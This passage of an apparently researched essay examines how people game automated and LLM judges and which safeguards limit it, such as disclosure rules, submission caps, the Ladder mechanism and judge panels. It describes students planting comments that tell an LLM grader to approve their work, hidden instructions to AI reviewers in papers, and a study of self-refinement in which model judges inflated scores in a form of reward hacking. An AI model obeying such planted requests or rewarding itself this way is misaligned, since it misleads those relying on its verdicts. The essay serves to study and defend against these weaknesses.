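Invented content can't be the whole explanation, though, because the version of *Review Arcade* that allowed fabrication had only a small effect. Baumann and colleagues' models also rewrote the whole paper at once and could keep it consistent, while the editor in *Review Arcade* changed one passage at a time. The choice of rewriting model seems to matter too. GPT-5.4 raised scores more than the older GPT-5.1, and Qwen may be a weaker editor than either. The scoring scales also differed. Baumann and colleagues allowed scores with one decimal place, so a slight improvement could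 register, whereas scores from Hatzel and colleagues' judge could change only by half a point or more. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

Random variation in rescoring is a less likely explanation. The 60 papers were sampled at random rather than chosen for their low scores, so chance should have lowered about as many scores as it raised.

The rewrites also made the papers more alike. A standard measure of similarity between their opening sections rose by 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. Because the same two models rewrote them all, the papers converged without the copying that makes web publishers' pages resemble whichever page ranks first.

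### Text aimed at the judge

Conferences generally let authors use a language model to improve their writing, so an author who has one rewrite her paper may not be breaking any rule, as long as the result is true. But ICML, a machine-learning conference, rejects without review any paper that contains hidden instructions to an AI reviewer. Baumann and colleagues report that some scientists have hidden such instructions in their papers anyway.

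A language model takes its grading instructions and the submission as one stretch of text, so it may follow a request in the submission as if it came from the judge's owner. No earlier kind of judge had this weakness. In Page's program, a sentence asking for full marks would only have added a few words to the essay's length.

In *Hacking LLMs*, S. Anand describes a data science course in which students had to write a program that analysed a dataset, and then convince a language model that their work was good. He presented this as a challenge partly to head off complaints about unfair grading. Fewer than 20 students openly tried to persuade the grader, even though the task practically invited them to. Some inserted comments telling the model to approve everything, and at least one copied another student's comment and repeated it for emphasis.

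Some of these attempts worked at first. Anand responded by regrading submissions that got perfect or nearly perfect marks, with a warning to ignore such requests. If a submission still got full marks, he regraded it with progressively stricter warnings. The first warning caught most of the attempts, and a few survived until the third. Stricter grading could also be unfair. Under one instruction to be harsh, the model gave a zero to a program that clearly deserved better.

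Another student's comments argued at length that the program met each criterion. The program still scored well on the second grading, and Anand couldn't tell whether the comments had raised the score or the program was good. He thought it was good, but admitted the argument had influenced him as well. This kind of advocacy is hard to classify as gaming, since job applicants and scientists are expected to make a case for their work.

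Anand doesn't give the size of the class or mention students seeing scores between attempts, so his account provides little evidence about learning through feedback. The grader was GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old. He had split vague criteria into yes-or-no questions to make them more objective, but the model's verdicts were still inconsistent, and it sometimes gave almost the same reasons for a yes as for a no.

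People who set out to exploit LLM judges can do so. In 2024 and 2025, the data science platform Kaggle ran a contest called "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All", in which entrants tried to write texts that would make several LLM judges disagree. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) reports that entrants found numerous effective strategies. Anyone who can make judges disagree must have some control over individual verdicts, though this isn't the same as getting a high score from all of them. Like the 2001 contest against e-rater, this one shows what motivated people can do, but it doesn't show what an ordinary student or applicant would do.

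### Do human readers agree that the work improved?

The clearest comparison with human scores comes from older models. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 23 college application essays written by people, with the same model serving as author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10, and the author rewrote it. The researchers then hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds or humanities teaching jobs to score the essays by the same rubric. Three of them read each version. None of them saw the judge's comments or read two versions from the same series of rewrites.

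With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose while the human scores stalled and finally fell. People agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after the first round or declined in later ones. GPT-4 also gave its revised essays higher scores than people did, but the human scores were rising by the end.

The inflation seems to have come partly from the conversation history. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which received each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between judge and humans also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different amounts of the history. A student who keeps asking for a new score in the same chat might therefore get more inflated scores than one who starts a fresh chat each time, though nobody seems to have tested this with students.

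Both models are long obsolete, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, so current models may behave differently. The study still has a better design than most later ones because it includes blind human scores for every round.

No published experiment appears to combine human participants, several rounds of feedback from an LLM judge, and blind human scores of the results, all of which are needed to answer the question for people. Pan and colleagues included the rounds and the human scores, but software did the revising. Anand studied real students but reports no rounds of feedback. *Review Arcade* covered many more rounds and papers than either, but had no human revisers or human scores.

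Simulations can show how a particular judge responds to particular edits and how easily someone could make those edits. They are also the only practical way to rescore hundreds of unedited papers. Without that rescoring, the 36% in *Review Arcade* would have looked like a much bigger effect. Baumann and colleagues' simulation comes close to describing what an author does when she pastes her paper and its review into a chatbot and submits whatever comes back.

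Most people probably don't work the way the software does, and the differences could make them better or worse at gaming. An author would keep the version with the highest score, whereas Hatzel and colleagues compared only the first and last versions. She can read other people's advice and notice that comments about missing experiments come up every time. But she also knows what her paper is meant to say, so she may reject an edit that would raise the score but make a sentence false. Fear of getting caught might stop her too. A simulation can't show how many people would make such edits or how good their work would be afterwards.

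## Should a judge reveal its criteria?

An author who reads an LLM judge's comments learns what to fix, but may also learn how to get a higher score without fixing it. The owner of any judge faces this conflict. A student can't improve much without knowing why she got a 3, and a rejected borrower can't challenge a mistake she can't see. People also have little reason to trust an unexplained verdict, as the freelancers with a secret score found. But a student who reads "too few linking phrases" can also add some to gain points without improving her essay.

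### Choosing a rule that people will game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats judging as a game with two moves. The judge's owner publishes a rule, and each person then changes their features if they gain more from the verdict than they lose by changing. The owner wants the verdicts to match what people deserved before they changed anything, so she accounts for these changes when choosing the rule. The paper's opening example is a school that finds that children with many books at home do well. If parents know that the school counts books, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

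Suppose the school gives a child one point for every ten books at home and adds her points from a vocabulary test. It wants to admit children with a total of at least 10. Ten second-hand books cost $20, while raising the test result by one point takes $200 of tutoring. Every family will spend up to $100 to get a place, which is too little to gain a point through tutoring but enough to buy five points' worth of books. A cut-off of 10 therefore lets in children who started with as few as 5.

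The school can solve this by raising the cut-off to 15. A child who starts with 10 can still get in, while a child who starts with 9 would need $120 of books. The verdicts are now correct, but the child with 10 points has to spend $100 on unread books to get a place she already deserved. Hardt and colleagues measure success only by correct verdicts, so this waste doesn't count against the rule.

Given enough data, a raised cut-off can provably come as close as the owner likes to the best possible accuracy if the cost of a change is the price of what a person ends up with minus the price of what she had. For costs in general, no known method finds a nearly optimal rule quickly in every case. In a simulation based on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, a rule that allowed for gaming beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

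The school's solution also depends on every family paying the same prices. If half the families have no cheap bookshop nearby and pay $50 for ten books, they can gain only two points. The table shows the lowest starting total that gets a child in.

| Published cut-off | Families paying $20 | Families paying $50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 12 | 7 | 10 |
| 15 | 10 | 13 |

When one group can adapt to a rule more easily than another, no cut-off is right for both. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) points out that Hardt and colleagues' guarantee doesn't hold in this case. Publishing a rule may also change how easily people can adapt to it, for example by creating a market for coaching. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models cases where the ease of adapting depends on the rule, using university admissions based on test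 scores and extracurricular activities.

The school could instead give books less weight. At half a point for every ten books, the first group can buy 2.5 points and the second group 1, so the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1.5. The drawback is that books families bought to read also count for less.

### Paying Kenyans to look like high earners

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) tested a rule of this kind on 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that decide who gets a small loan by analysing how applicants use their phones. Regulations prevented the researchers from lending to participants, so they built a similar app that paid people according to what it inferred about them.

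In some weeks, the app only recorded how people used their phones. In others, it paid them for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. How much people changed a behaviour when paid showed how hard it was to fake. In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings a week if it classified them as, for instance, high earners.

Some participants knew only that aim. Others also saw the formula in plain words. One example in the experiment's online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) deducts 1 shilling for every ten texts sent and adds 5 for every ten calls made. Those who saw the formula also had sliders showing what different behaviour would earn, which gave them unlimited free queries.

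The robust rule relies on a simple model of gaming. If each extra call earns β cents, and the effort of changing the number of calls grows with the square of the change, a person's net gain is

β × change − ½ × c × change²

where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. The gain is largest when the change equals β/c, which adds β²/c to the payment. Halving a weight therefore halves the gaming and reduces its effect on the payment to a quarter.

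The table compares the robust rule for high earners with a standard one fitted to ordinary phone use. Weights are in cents per action.

| Behaviour | Difficulty (c) | Standard weight | Robust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Making a call | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

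Texting is much easier to change than calling. By the model's estimates, the standard rule's weight on texts would lead a typical participant to send about 11 fewer a week, and the robust rule's weight about three fewer. The two rules put nearly the same weight on calls.

If everyone changed a behaviour by the same amount, the formula could subtract that amount from every payment and lose no accuracy, just as the school could raise its cut-off. Errors arise because people change their behaviour by different amounts. A participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as one at the 10th, and easily changed behaviours varied most between people. The robust rule therefore usually gives these behaviours less weight, but it can give one more weight if the people who find it easy to fake are the ones the judge is looking for.

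The next table shows the typical error in payments, averaged over eight characteristics that the app tried to guess.

| What participants knew | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only the aim | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| The aim and the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. The robust rule, when disclosed, had an error 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 18%. That figure combines the effects of disclosure and switching rules. Disclosing the robust rule increased its error by 11% compared with keeping it secret. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the research, estimated the 9.3% increase at about 8%, based on three characteristics.

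The results behind these averages varied widely between characteristics. For income alone, disclosing the standard rule increased the error by less than 4%, and the robust rule's advantage could easily be due to chance. Some of the other targets described phone use itself, such as how many texts a person had sent in an earlier week, which is presumably much easier to fake with a phone than income. The app was also a weak judge to begin with, since phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income. A more accurate judge might lose more accuracy from disclosure.

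Most owners can't run an experiment like this to measure how hard each feature is to fake, but they could ask people to guess. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 171 people, including researchers and online workers, and their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulties. Still, the researchers' model predicts that a disclosed rule for estimating income would achieve about four-fifths of the robust rule's improvement if it were based on these guesses. It also predicts that the guesses wouldn't help a rule for estimating intelligence.

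### When a published rule leads to real work

The Kenyan participants could only game the judge, not improve, because making more calls doesn't raise anybody's income. A teacher who publishes a grading scheme, by contrast, hopes pupils will respond by studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when that can happen.

In their classroom example, the final grade combines a test and homework. Studying helps with both, but a student can also cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of studying adds two marks to each, while an hour of cheating adds three to the test and an hour of copying adds three to the homework. A student who wanted the highest mark on only one of them would cheat or copy.

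If the teacher gives the two equal weight, however, an hour of studying adds two marks to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 marks and becomes the best choice. If each further hour of an activity adds as many marks as the first, studying is the best choice whenever the test's weight is between one-third and two-thirds.

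Kleinberg and Raghavan's general condition depends on how much dishonest time it takes to replace an hour of studying. Here it takes two-thirds of an hour of cheating and two-thirds of an hour of copying:

2/3 + 2/3 ≈ 1.33 hours

This is more than an hour, so the teacher can find weights that make studying the best choice. If cheating and copying each added five marks an hour, replacing an hour of study would take only 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 hours. The student would get the same marks in 12 fewer minutes, so no weights could make studying the best choice.

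They also prove that the teacher doesn't need a complicated formula. If any rule that never penalises higher marks can get students to study, some weighted sum of the marks can too. The proof doesn't cover rules that penalise excess, such as search rankers' penalties for keyword stuffing.

Publishing the weights can therefore help when honest work raises several features at once and each trick raises only one. A pupil using eRevise who adds a new fact and explains it gets credit for evidence, explanation and length, while one who adds padding gets credit only for length. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a review website that ranks restaurants by ratings and visits. Better food raises both, while paying for fake reviews raises only ratings and paying for fake visits raises only visits.

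The theory assumes that the owner knows how effort turns into features and that people respond perfectly to the rule. The second assumption is doubtful because most people in Ebrahimi and colleagues' admissions experiment divided their time badly even when they could see the true weights. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who don't fully know the rule or what causes what.

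### How well does secrecy protect a judge?

Keeping the criteria secret worked fairly well in Kenya. Björkegren and colleagues estimated how participants changed each behaviour that a formula rewarded or penalised. Among people who had seen the formula, 75% of these changes were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 38% among those who knew only the aim. In the high-earner challenge, people who knew only the aim made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded, though these differences could be due to chance. They had to guess the criteria, like the job applicants who assumed that AI prefers analytical people, and they learned their earnings only once a week.

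Someone who can test a secret rule repeatedly can learn it from the results. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who studied a phone-based lender for several months. He used 30 SIM cards to generate data, worked out what the lender's program approved, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Coaching firms can legally pool results in a similar way. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from verdicts.

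Secrecy therefore protects a judge mainly when people get little feedback and can't combine it. Job applicants who hear nothing back may not figure out an employer's filter for years, but a 12-year-old and his mother figured out Edgenuity's keyword rule from a few marks. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) notes that people still try to manipulate a rule they can't see. They may waste effort on tricks that don't work, such as speaking to a language test in a robotic voice.

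Owners often combine secrecy with retraining, replacing a rule once people have learnt to exploit it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining with settings chosen to show how badly it can go. The first rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on the data used to build it and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining reduced the error to about 1,500, but it returned to 4,200 with the next version, and the rules kept alternating between relying on a feature that was easy to fake and ignoring it. A robust rule had an error of about 7. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining did much better and nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds, but then got worse.

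Uncertainty about the criteria can itself discourage gaming. Björkegren and colleagues point out that cautious people will put less effort into changing a feature if they aren't sure that it counts. For the same reason, a student might not add evidence if she doesn't know whether the judge rewards it.

Secrecy also affects who benefits from gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that it favours insiders who know how the system works. A candidate who can pay a well-informed coach has a similar advantage over one who can't. Publishing the rule gives both candidates the same information, but one may still be better able to use it. In Kenya, participants who described themselves as good with technology found it about 9% easier to change their behaviour, and the school's published cut-off favoured families near a cheap bookshop. Publishing a rule probably does most to reduce the advantage of paid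 advice when the rule is simple enough to follow without help.

### Aims, rubrics, weights and comments

An owner can disclose a judge's aim without publishing the whole formula. This seems to do little harm, at least at first. In Kenya, the standard rule's error was $3.78 when people knew only the aim, compared with $3.66 in weeks when their behaviour didn't affect their pay. But the participants' wrong guesses suggest that knowing only the aim is also little help to someone who wants to improve.

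A rubric goes further and describes good work. Revealing it is safer the more closely the program's features match that description. A student who responds to the GRE rubric by finding compelling reasons has improved her essay, but one who guesses that the program rewards rare words can memorise a list of them without improving hers.

Exact weights are the most useful disclosure for someone who wants to game the judge, and often the least useful for someone who wants to improve. A student who knows that a linking phrase adds 0.3 points still doesn't know where her argument needs one. Publishing weights makes most sense when the features are hard to fake or when, as in the classroom example, honest work earns a higher score than any trick. Publishing an LLM judge's full prompt and model name has a similar effect to publishing weights.

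Comments on a single submission can disclose either the rubric or the weights. From a comment such as "Explain how your second example supports your claim", a student learns what good work requires. If the comment is "Your two linking phrases earned 0.6 points", she can work out that each phrase is worth 0.3. When the score is a weighted sum, a full breakdown of one essay's score reveals the weight of every feature in the essay. Sending every student such a breakdown therefore effectively discloses the formula, even if the school means to keep it secret.

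Björkegren and colleagues compared only two levels of disclosure, the aim on its own and the full formula plus a calculator. Their 23% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy a judge would lose if its owner disclosed a rubric or sent useful comments.

The law may prevent owners from keeping a judge's criteria secret. Articles 13 to 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems, as Björkegren and colleagues note. That phrase alone doesn't settle whether organisations must disclose the weights or only describe what counts. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights also called for explanations, but as a policy document it created no legal duty.

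Someone who wants to contest a decision may not need to know the program's weights. If a lender has wrongly recorded a payment as missed, the borrower needs to see that entry and have a way to correct it. Showing people the facts a program used about them reveals much less about how to game it than publishing its formula would.

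## Which safeguards limit what repeated querying can gain?

The owner of a judge can limit what people learn from its scores by giving fewer scores, making them less precise or delaying them, but this usually makes the scores less useful to honest users too.

### Fewer tries

A cap on tries limits both how much people can gain by luck and how much they can learn about the judge. The student who kept the best of ten noisy scores gained 0.62 points on average, but with three tries she would gain only 0.34. Three tries are also too few to work out the four unknown numbers in the invented essay formula. But a cap does little to stop people who share what they learn, because a forum with 1,000 members still has 1,000 tries if each member gets one.

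Most of the evidence comes from programming courses, where an autograder runs students' programs through a set of tests. In *Stop the (Autograder) Insanity*, Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021) complain that their students at the University of British Columbia were "learning the grader, not learning the concepts". They allowed unlimited submissions, but whenever a pair of students submitted a program that scored lower than their last one, the pair permanently lost half the difference from their final grade.

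Pairs submitted an average of 4.6 times, down from 9.0 the previous semester, although the earlier figure includes work that students uploaded without asking for a grade. The median grade hardly changed (97% to 96%), but the mean dropped from 92% to 82%. Penalties averaged only 1.5 points, so most of that drop has another cause. Some students may have settled for lower grades, since 12 pairs reported stopping at 90 to 95% rather than risk another submission. Another pair said they failed because they waited too long to submit and missed the deadline.

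*Evaluation of Submission Limits and Regression Penalties to Improve Student Behavior* (2023) compared regression penalties with a cap on submissions among 224 students at one university. Both policies reduced trial and error and similar habits, by up to 85%, and students preferred the cap. Students were randomly assigned to one of the two policies, but the comparison with unlimited tries used a different class, so the 85% figure is less certain than the comparison between the policies.

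Neither study measured gaming, and a student who succeeds by trial and error may still end up with a working program. Limiting attempts also disadvantages honest students. Students surveyed in *Effect of Automated Instantaneous Feedback, Unlimited Submission Attempts, and Optional Exercises* (Lubarda, Phan and colleagues, 2023) said that unlimited attempts helped them judge their progress and motivated them to keep improving. *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (2025) found that students at five community colleges were more likely to improve their score if they had checked the feedback on their previous submission, though more motivated students may simply check feedback more often.

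### Later and coarser scores

Delaying feedback slows each experiment. *A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects* (Leinonen, Denny and Whalley, 2022) describes a course that in 2019 gave automated feedback only at two fixed times before the final deadline. In 2020, students got feedback instantly but lost marks if they submitted a task more than twice. Average project marks were almost the same, at 86.8% in 2019 and 88.7% in 2020.

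Students seemed to prefer the delay. In 2019, 87.5% agreed that they had received helpful feedback, compared with 71.7% in 2020, though the penalties and the pandemic may explain some of the difference. The delay may have hurt students who started late. Among students already at risk of failing, those who submitted in time for the first round of feedback averaged 72.7% on the project, compared with 40.2% for those who submitted only at the final deadline. Better-organised students probably submit earlier anyway, so the feedback probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

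Rounding scores doesn't stop an attacker who can submit many times. Blum and Hardt (2015) show this in *The Ladder* for machine-learning contests, in which entrants submit predictions and the organiser scores them against hidden answers. Suppose the answers are all yes or no. An entrant who knows nothing about the problem can submit many sets of random guesses, keep the sets that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. Each of these sets was slightly lucky on the hidden answers, and the vote combines their small advantages, so the entrant climbs the leaderboard. On any other examples, the combined guesses are no better than a coin toss. With 4,000 hidden answers, this works even if the organiser rounds scores to the nearest 1.6 percentage points.

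This is an extreme case of overfitting, which means adapting an entry to the quirks of the particular examples used to score it.

### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's solution is to report a new score only when it clearly beats the entrant's previous best. They write the method in terms of errors, but it is easier to follow with scores:

1. Choose a margin, such as one percentage point.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden examples.
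3. If it beats the last reported score by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and report it.
4. Otherwise, report the old score again.

The first submission always gets a score. Here is how five submissions might go with a margin of one point.

| Submission | Score on hidden examples | Score needed | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | any | 70% |
| 2 | 70.8% | above 71% | 70% |
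| 3 | 71.6% | above 71% | 72% |
| 4 | 69.9% | above 73% | 72% |
| 5 | 73.4% | above 73% | 73% |

The second submission was slightly better than the first, and the fourth was worse than the third, but in both cases the entrant learns only that there was no clear gain. A random guesser therefore can't accumulate small lucky gains. With a margin of one point, the reported score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions someone makes, and every other reply repeats the old score.

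Blum and Hardt measure a leaderboard's error by comparing the reported score with the true score of the best submission so far, and taking the largest gap at any point in the contest. The true score is what a submission would get on an unlimited supply of similar examples. With k submissions, n hidden examples and scores from 0 to 1, the errors are, leaving out constant factors:

ordinary leaderboard, under attack: at least √(k/n)

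Ladder, whatever entrants do: at most (log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The Ladder's bound holds with high probability if the organiser chooses a suitable margin. With 4,000 hidden examples, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies this bound by only about 1.1, while the ordinary leaderboard's expression grows tenfold. However, halving the Ladder's bound takes about eight times as many hidden examples, compared with four times for the ordinary leaderboard's expression. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduced this to just under six times with a randomised version.

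The guarantee is also loose. For 100 submissions and 4,000 examples, the second expression is about 0.15, or 15 percentage points, which is too large to reassure many organisers. The Ladder did much better in a simulation of the random-guessing attack. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own margin by requiring each new submission to beat the best one by more than one standard error. Its reported scores stayed within the range expected by chance, while an ordinary leaderboard's scores were badly inflated.

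The guarantee holds however entrants make their submissions, provided that the hidden examples are a random sample of the kind that will matter in the end and each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that if an entrant holds M accounts, the organiser needs roughly M times as many hidden examples for the same accuracy. Entrants who share their scores on a forum would cause the same problem. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each entrant, so that extra accounts don't help.

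The Ladder makes sure that a score on the hidden examples is a good guide to the score on new ones, but it doesn't repair a judge that rewards the wrong thing. Including an essay's text twice fooled ETS's neural scorer, and this works on new essays too because it doesn't depend on luck with a particular sample. If the trick raised the score by more than the margin, the Ladder would report the higher score, which would accurately reflect how the judge scores new essays.

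This safeguard also works poorly with an LLM judge that gives the same text different scores. In a contest, resubmitting an unchanged entry gets the same result, but with this judge, one of many identical uploads may clear the margin by chance.

### How much do contest entrants overfit?

Kaggle, which hosts many such contests, shows entrants their scores on one part of the hidden data (the public scores) and decides the winner by their scores on another part (the private scores). If entrants overfit to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 contests and found little sign of overfitting.

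The study's most detailed analysis covered 34 contests scored by the percentage of correct predictions. In most of these, public and private scores differed by less than two points on average, and either was about equally likely to be higher. Five contests had larger gaps. In one, the organisers hadn't split the data at random. Another had data from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples. Even in the most popular contest, with more than 35,000 submissions, the two scores matched closely. Among the top 10% of submissions to another large contest, public scores were about one point higher than private scores.

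Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples, and doubt that limiting the reuse of test data makes results more reliable. But Kaggle already limited how often people could submit, and entrants knew the public score wouldn't decide the prize, so these contests can't show what would happen without either safeguard. Another possible explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that if people use the leaderboard only to check whether a new version clearly beats their best one, they are in effect applying the Ladder themselves.

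A more recent simulation had no separate private score. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and repeatedly picked the best of 30 settings using the same data that produced the reported score. This inflated scores only mildly and barely changed the models' ranking when all of them had the same advantage. For people, a similar result would be somewhat reassuring in a competition, but not in an exam with a fixed pass mark. Tuning this way is also unfair if only some people do it. Fregonara and colleagues cite another study in which a single model, deliberately tuned on test data, reached the top ranks of several leaderboards.

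This offers little reassurance about essay scorers. A prediction contest rewards correct predictions, which is what the organiser wants, and Roelofs and colleagues think competitors found it easier to make real progress than to overfit substantially. With an essay scorer, pasting in a paragraph may be an easier way to raise the score than improving the argument.

### Averaging several runs

An LLM judge's score can be split into three parts:

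score = quality + bias + luck

Averaging several runs of the judge reduces the luck in a score, because luck changes from run to run. It doesn't reduce bias, which is whatever the judge consistently adds or subtracts for things that don't affect quality. If one run has a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 16 runs has a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected gain from luck in the best of ten uploads then falls from 0.62 points to 0.15, but the owner has to pay for 16 times as many runs.

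Averaging a judge's scores over many runs reduces noise but doesn't change the bias. A pointless linking phrase that adds 0.3 points on average still adds 0.3 when the score is averaged over a thousand runs. Averaging also makes the bias easier to find. A student who would need 32 uploads of each version to measure an edit's effect would need only two of each if every reported score were an average of 16 runs. Averaging the scores that count and keeping practice scores noisy would therefore be safer, though honest students would get worse feedback.

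*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows how large a judge's bias can be. Five language models answered 80 two-part questions and judged one another's answers. The answers of an older, small Qwen model averaged 8.02 out of 10 when Qwen judged them and 5.99 when Claude did. Running Qwen more often would only have measured its leniency more precisely. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for language models in the German public sector, found that scores differed two to four times as much among three judges as among ten runs of the same judge.

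### Panels of judges

Using several judges helps if they have different weaknesses. Suppose a linking phrase raises one judge's score by 0.3 and leaves two others unchanged. The average rises by 0.1, and the middle score may not change. If the phrase works equally well on all three, the average rises by 0.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how different nine language models from seven families really are. The models decided, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

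effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. However many similar judges the owner adds, the panel can't exceed about 2.6 votes.

The panel of nine judges got 72.0% of the answers right, and its best member got 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. These errors occurred on short texts, without any attempt to game the judges, so they suggest but don't demonstrate that the judges share weaknesses people could exploit.

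Using less similar judges could help, provided they aren't just worse at judging. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found that, in a debate competition, small Llama models' scores correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.27) with those of leading models. The researchers say these weaker judges added less redundant information, but random scores would also correlate poorly with the other judges' scores.

Changing how judges' votes are counted can matter more than adding judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges of AI-written feedback on faulty student programs. The models recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. The researchers also used the judges to estimate how often each model's feedback was right. Majority voting reduced the largest error in these estimates only from 17.6% to 14.8%,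 while rejecting feedback when at least four of the 14 judges objected reduced it to 2.8%. If this rule were applied to people's work, four mistaken judges could overrule ten correct ones and fail good work.

### Separating practice from the decision

An owner can let people practise freely on one judge and use another for the decision. Lucky practice scores then don't carry over, and neither do tricks that work only on the practice judge. Pearson has moved toward this by offering a practice scorer and having humans mark content in the exam.

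Changing which submission counts can remove some of the benefit of repeated tries. *Teaching Python programming with automatic assessment and feedback provision* (2015) describes a course in which students could resubmit for feedback but only the first mark counted. On one assignment, 109 of 423 students resubmitted even though they couldn't gain any marks, but most students didn't use the extra feedback. The rule also gives no credit for learning from mistakes, and a student who has found a trick on earlier assignments can still use it on the first try at a later one.

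The judge used for practice and the judge that makes the final decision need to value the same qualities but have different weaknesses. Practice can mislead honest people, such as job applicants, if the judges differ too much, while tricks learned on one will also work on the other if they are too similar. Shabadi, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Strategies To Break Judges*, found that some weaknesses transfer between LLM judges.

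Replacing the judge from time to time makes old tricks less reliable, but it may also change the results of honest people. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that overall results can stay almost the same after a change of judge while many individual verdicts change. An owner who checks only the average could miss that a candidate now fails with an essay that passed before.

Zhu and colleagues instead rotate judges, so that each scores an equal share of the work. Over many answers, the strict and lenient judges balance out, though any bias they all share remains. If the full panel's ranking is taken as correct, a single judge put the wrong model first 51% of the time with five judgements per question, compared with 20% for rotation. Rotation doesn't even out the marking for a candidate with only one essay, because her mark depends on which judge scores it.

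### Human marking of a sample

People can also mark a random sample of the work. If they mark one essay in twenty, 95% of the gamed essays will keep their scores, so the owner can use the sample mainly to estimate how far to trust the judge. AICET used human marks to estimate how often each judge wrongly accepted or rejected feedback, then corrected for those mistakes. With five human-marked sets of feedback, this reduced the largest error to 1.2%, but the marking took about 200 hours.

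LLM judges can't replace much of the human marking. Kohli cites a 2025 proof that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human marks needed by more than half. A correction can also go out of date if people learn a new trick after humans have marked the sample.

### Comparing the machine's gain with the human gain

Blind human scores can show how much of the machine's gain is real. The owner keeps the first and last versions of essays from, say, 200 randomly chosen students, and two trained readers independently mark every version blind. Suppose these are the averages on a scale from 1 to 6:

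| | First version | Last version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 3.1 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Human readers | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.2 |

unconfirmed gain = machine gain − human gain = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

The readers' scores rise only a quarter as much as the machine's, so three quarters of the machine's gain is unconfirmed. The machine already scored the first versions 0.2 points higher than the readers did, but that doesn't affect the result because the test compares gains. If the difference between the two gains has a standard deviation of one point across students, the plausible range for the unconfirmed gain is about 0.46 to 0.74 points. With only 20 students, it would be roughly 0.1 to 1.1.

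Luck or a difference in scale could also explain some of the gap between the machine's gain and the human readers' gain. Students may have stopped after a lucky score, so the owner should run the machine several more times on both versions. If its gain falls from 0.8 to 0.6, luck accounts for 0.2 points, and the human readers' gain of 0.2 leaves 0.4 unconfirmed. Human readers may also use a narrower range of marks. If their marks on first versions vary half as much as the machine's, their gain is equivalent to 0.4 on the machine's scale, which confirms half of the original gain. But human readers also reward some surface features, so part of their gain may not be real improvement.

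The test requires 800 human marks, which would take about 67 hours at five minutes each. Honest students need only agree to the use of their drafts. Repeating the test each term would show whether the unconfirmed gain is growing, as one would expect if students are learning to exploit the judge. Someone should also read the essays with the largest gaps to find out which edits raised the machine's score but not the human marks.
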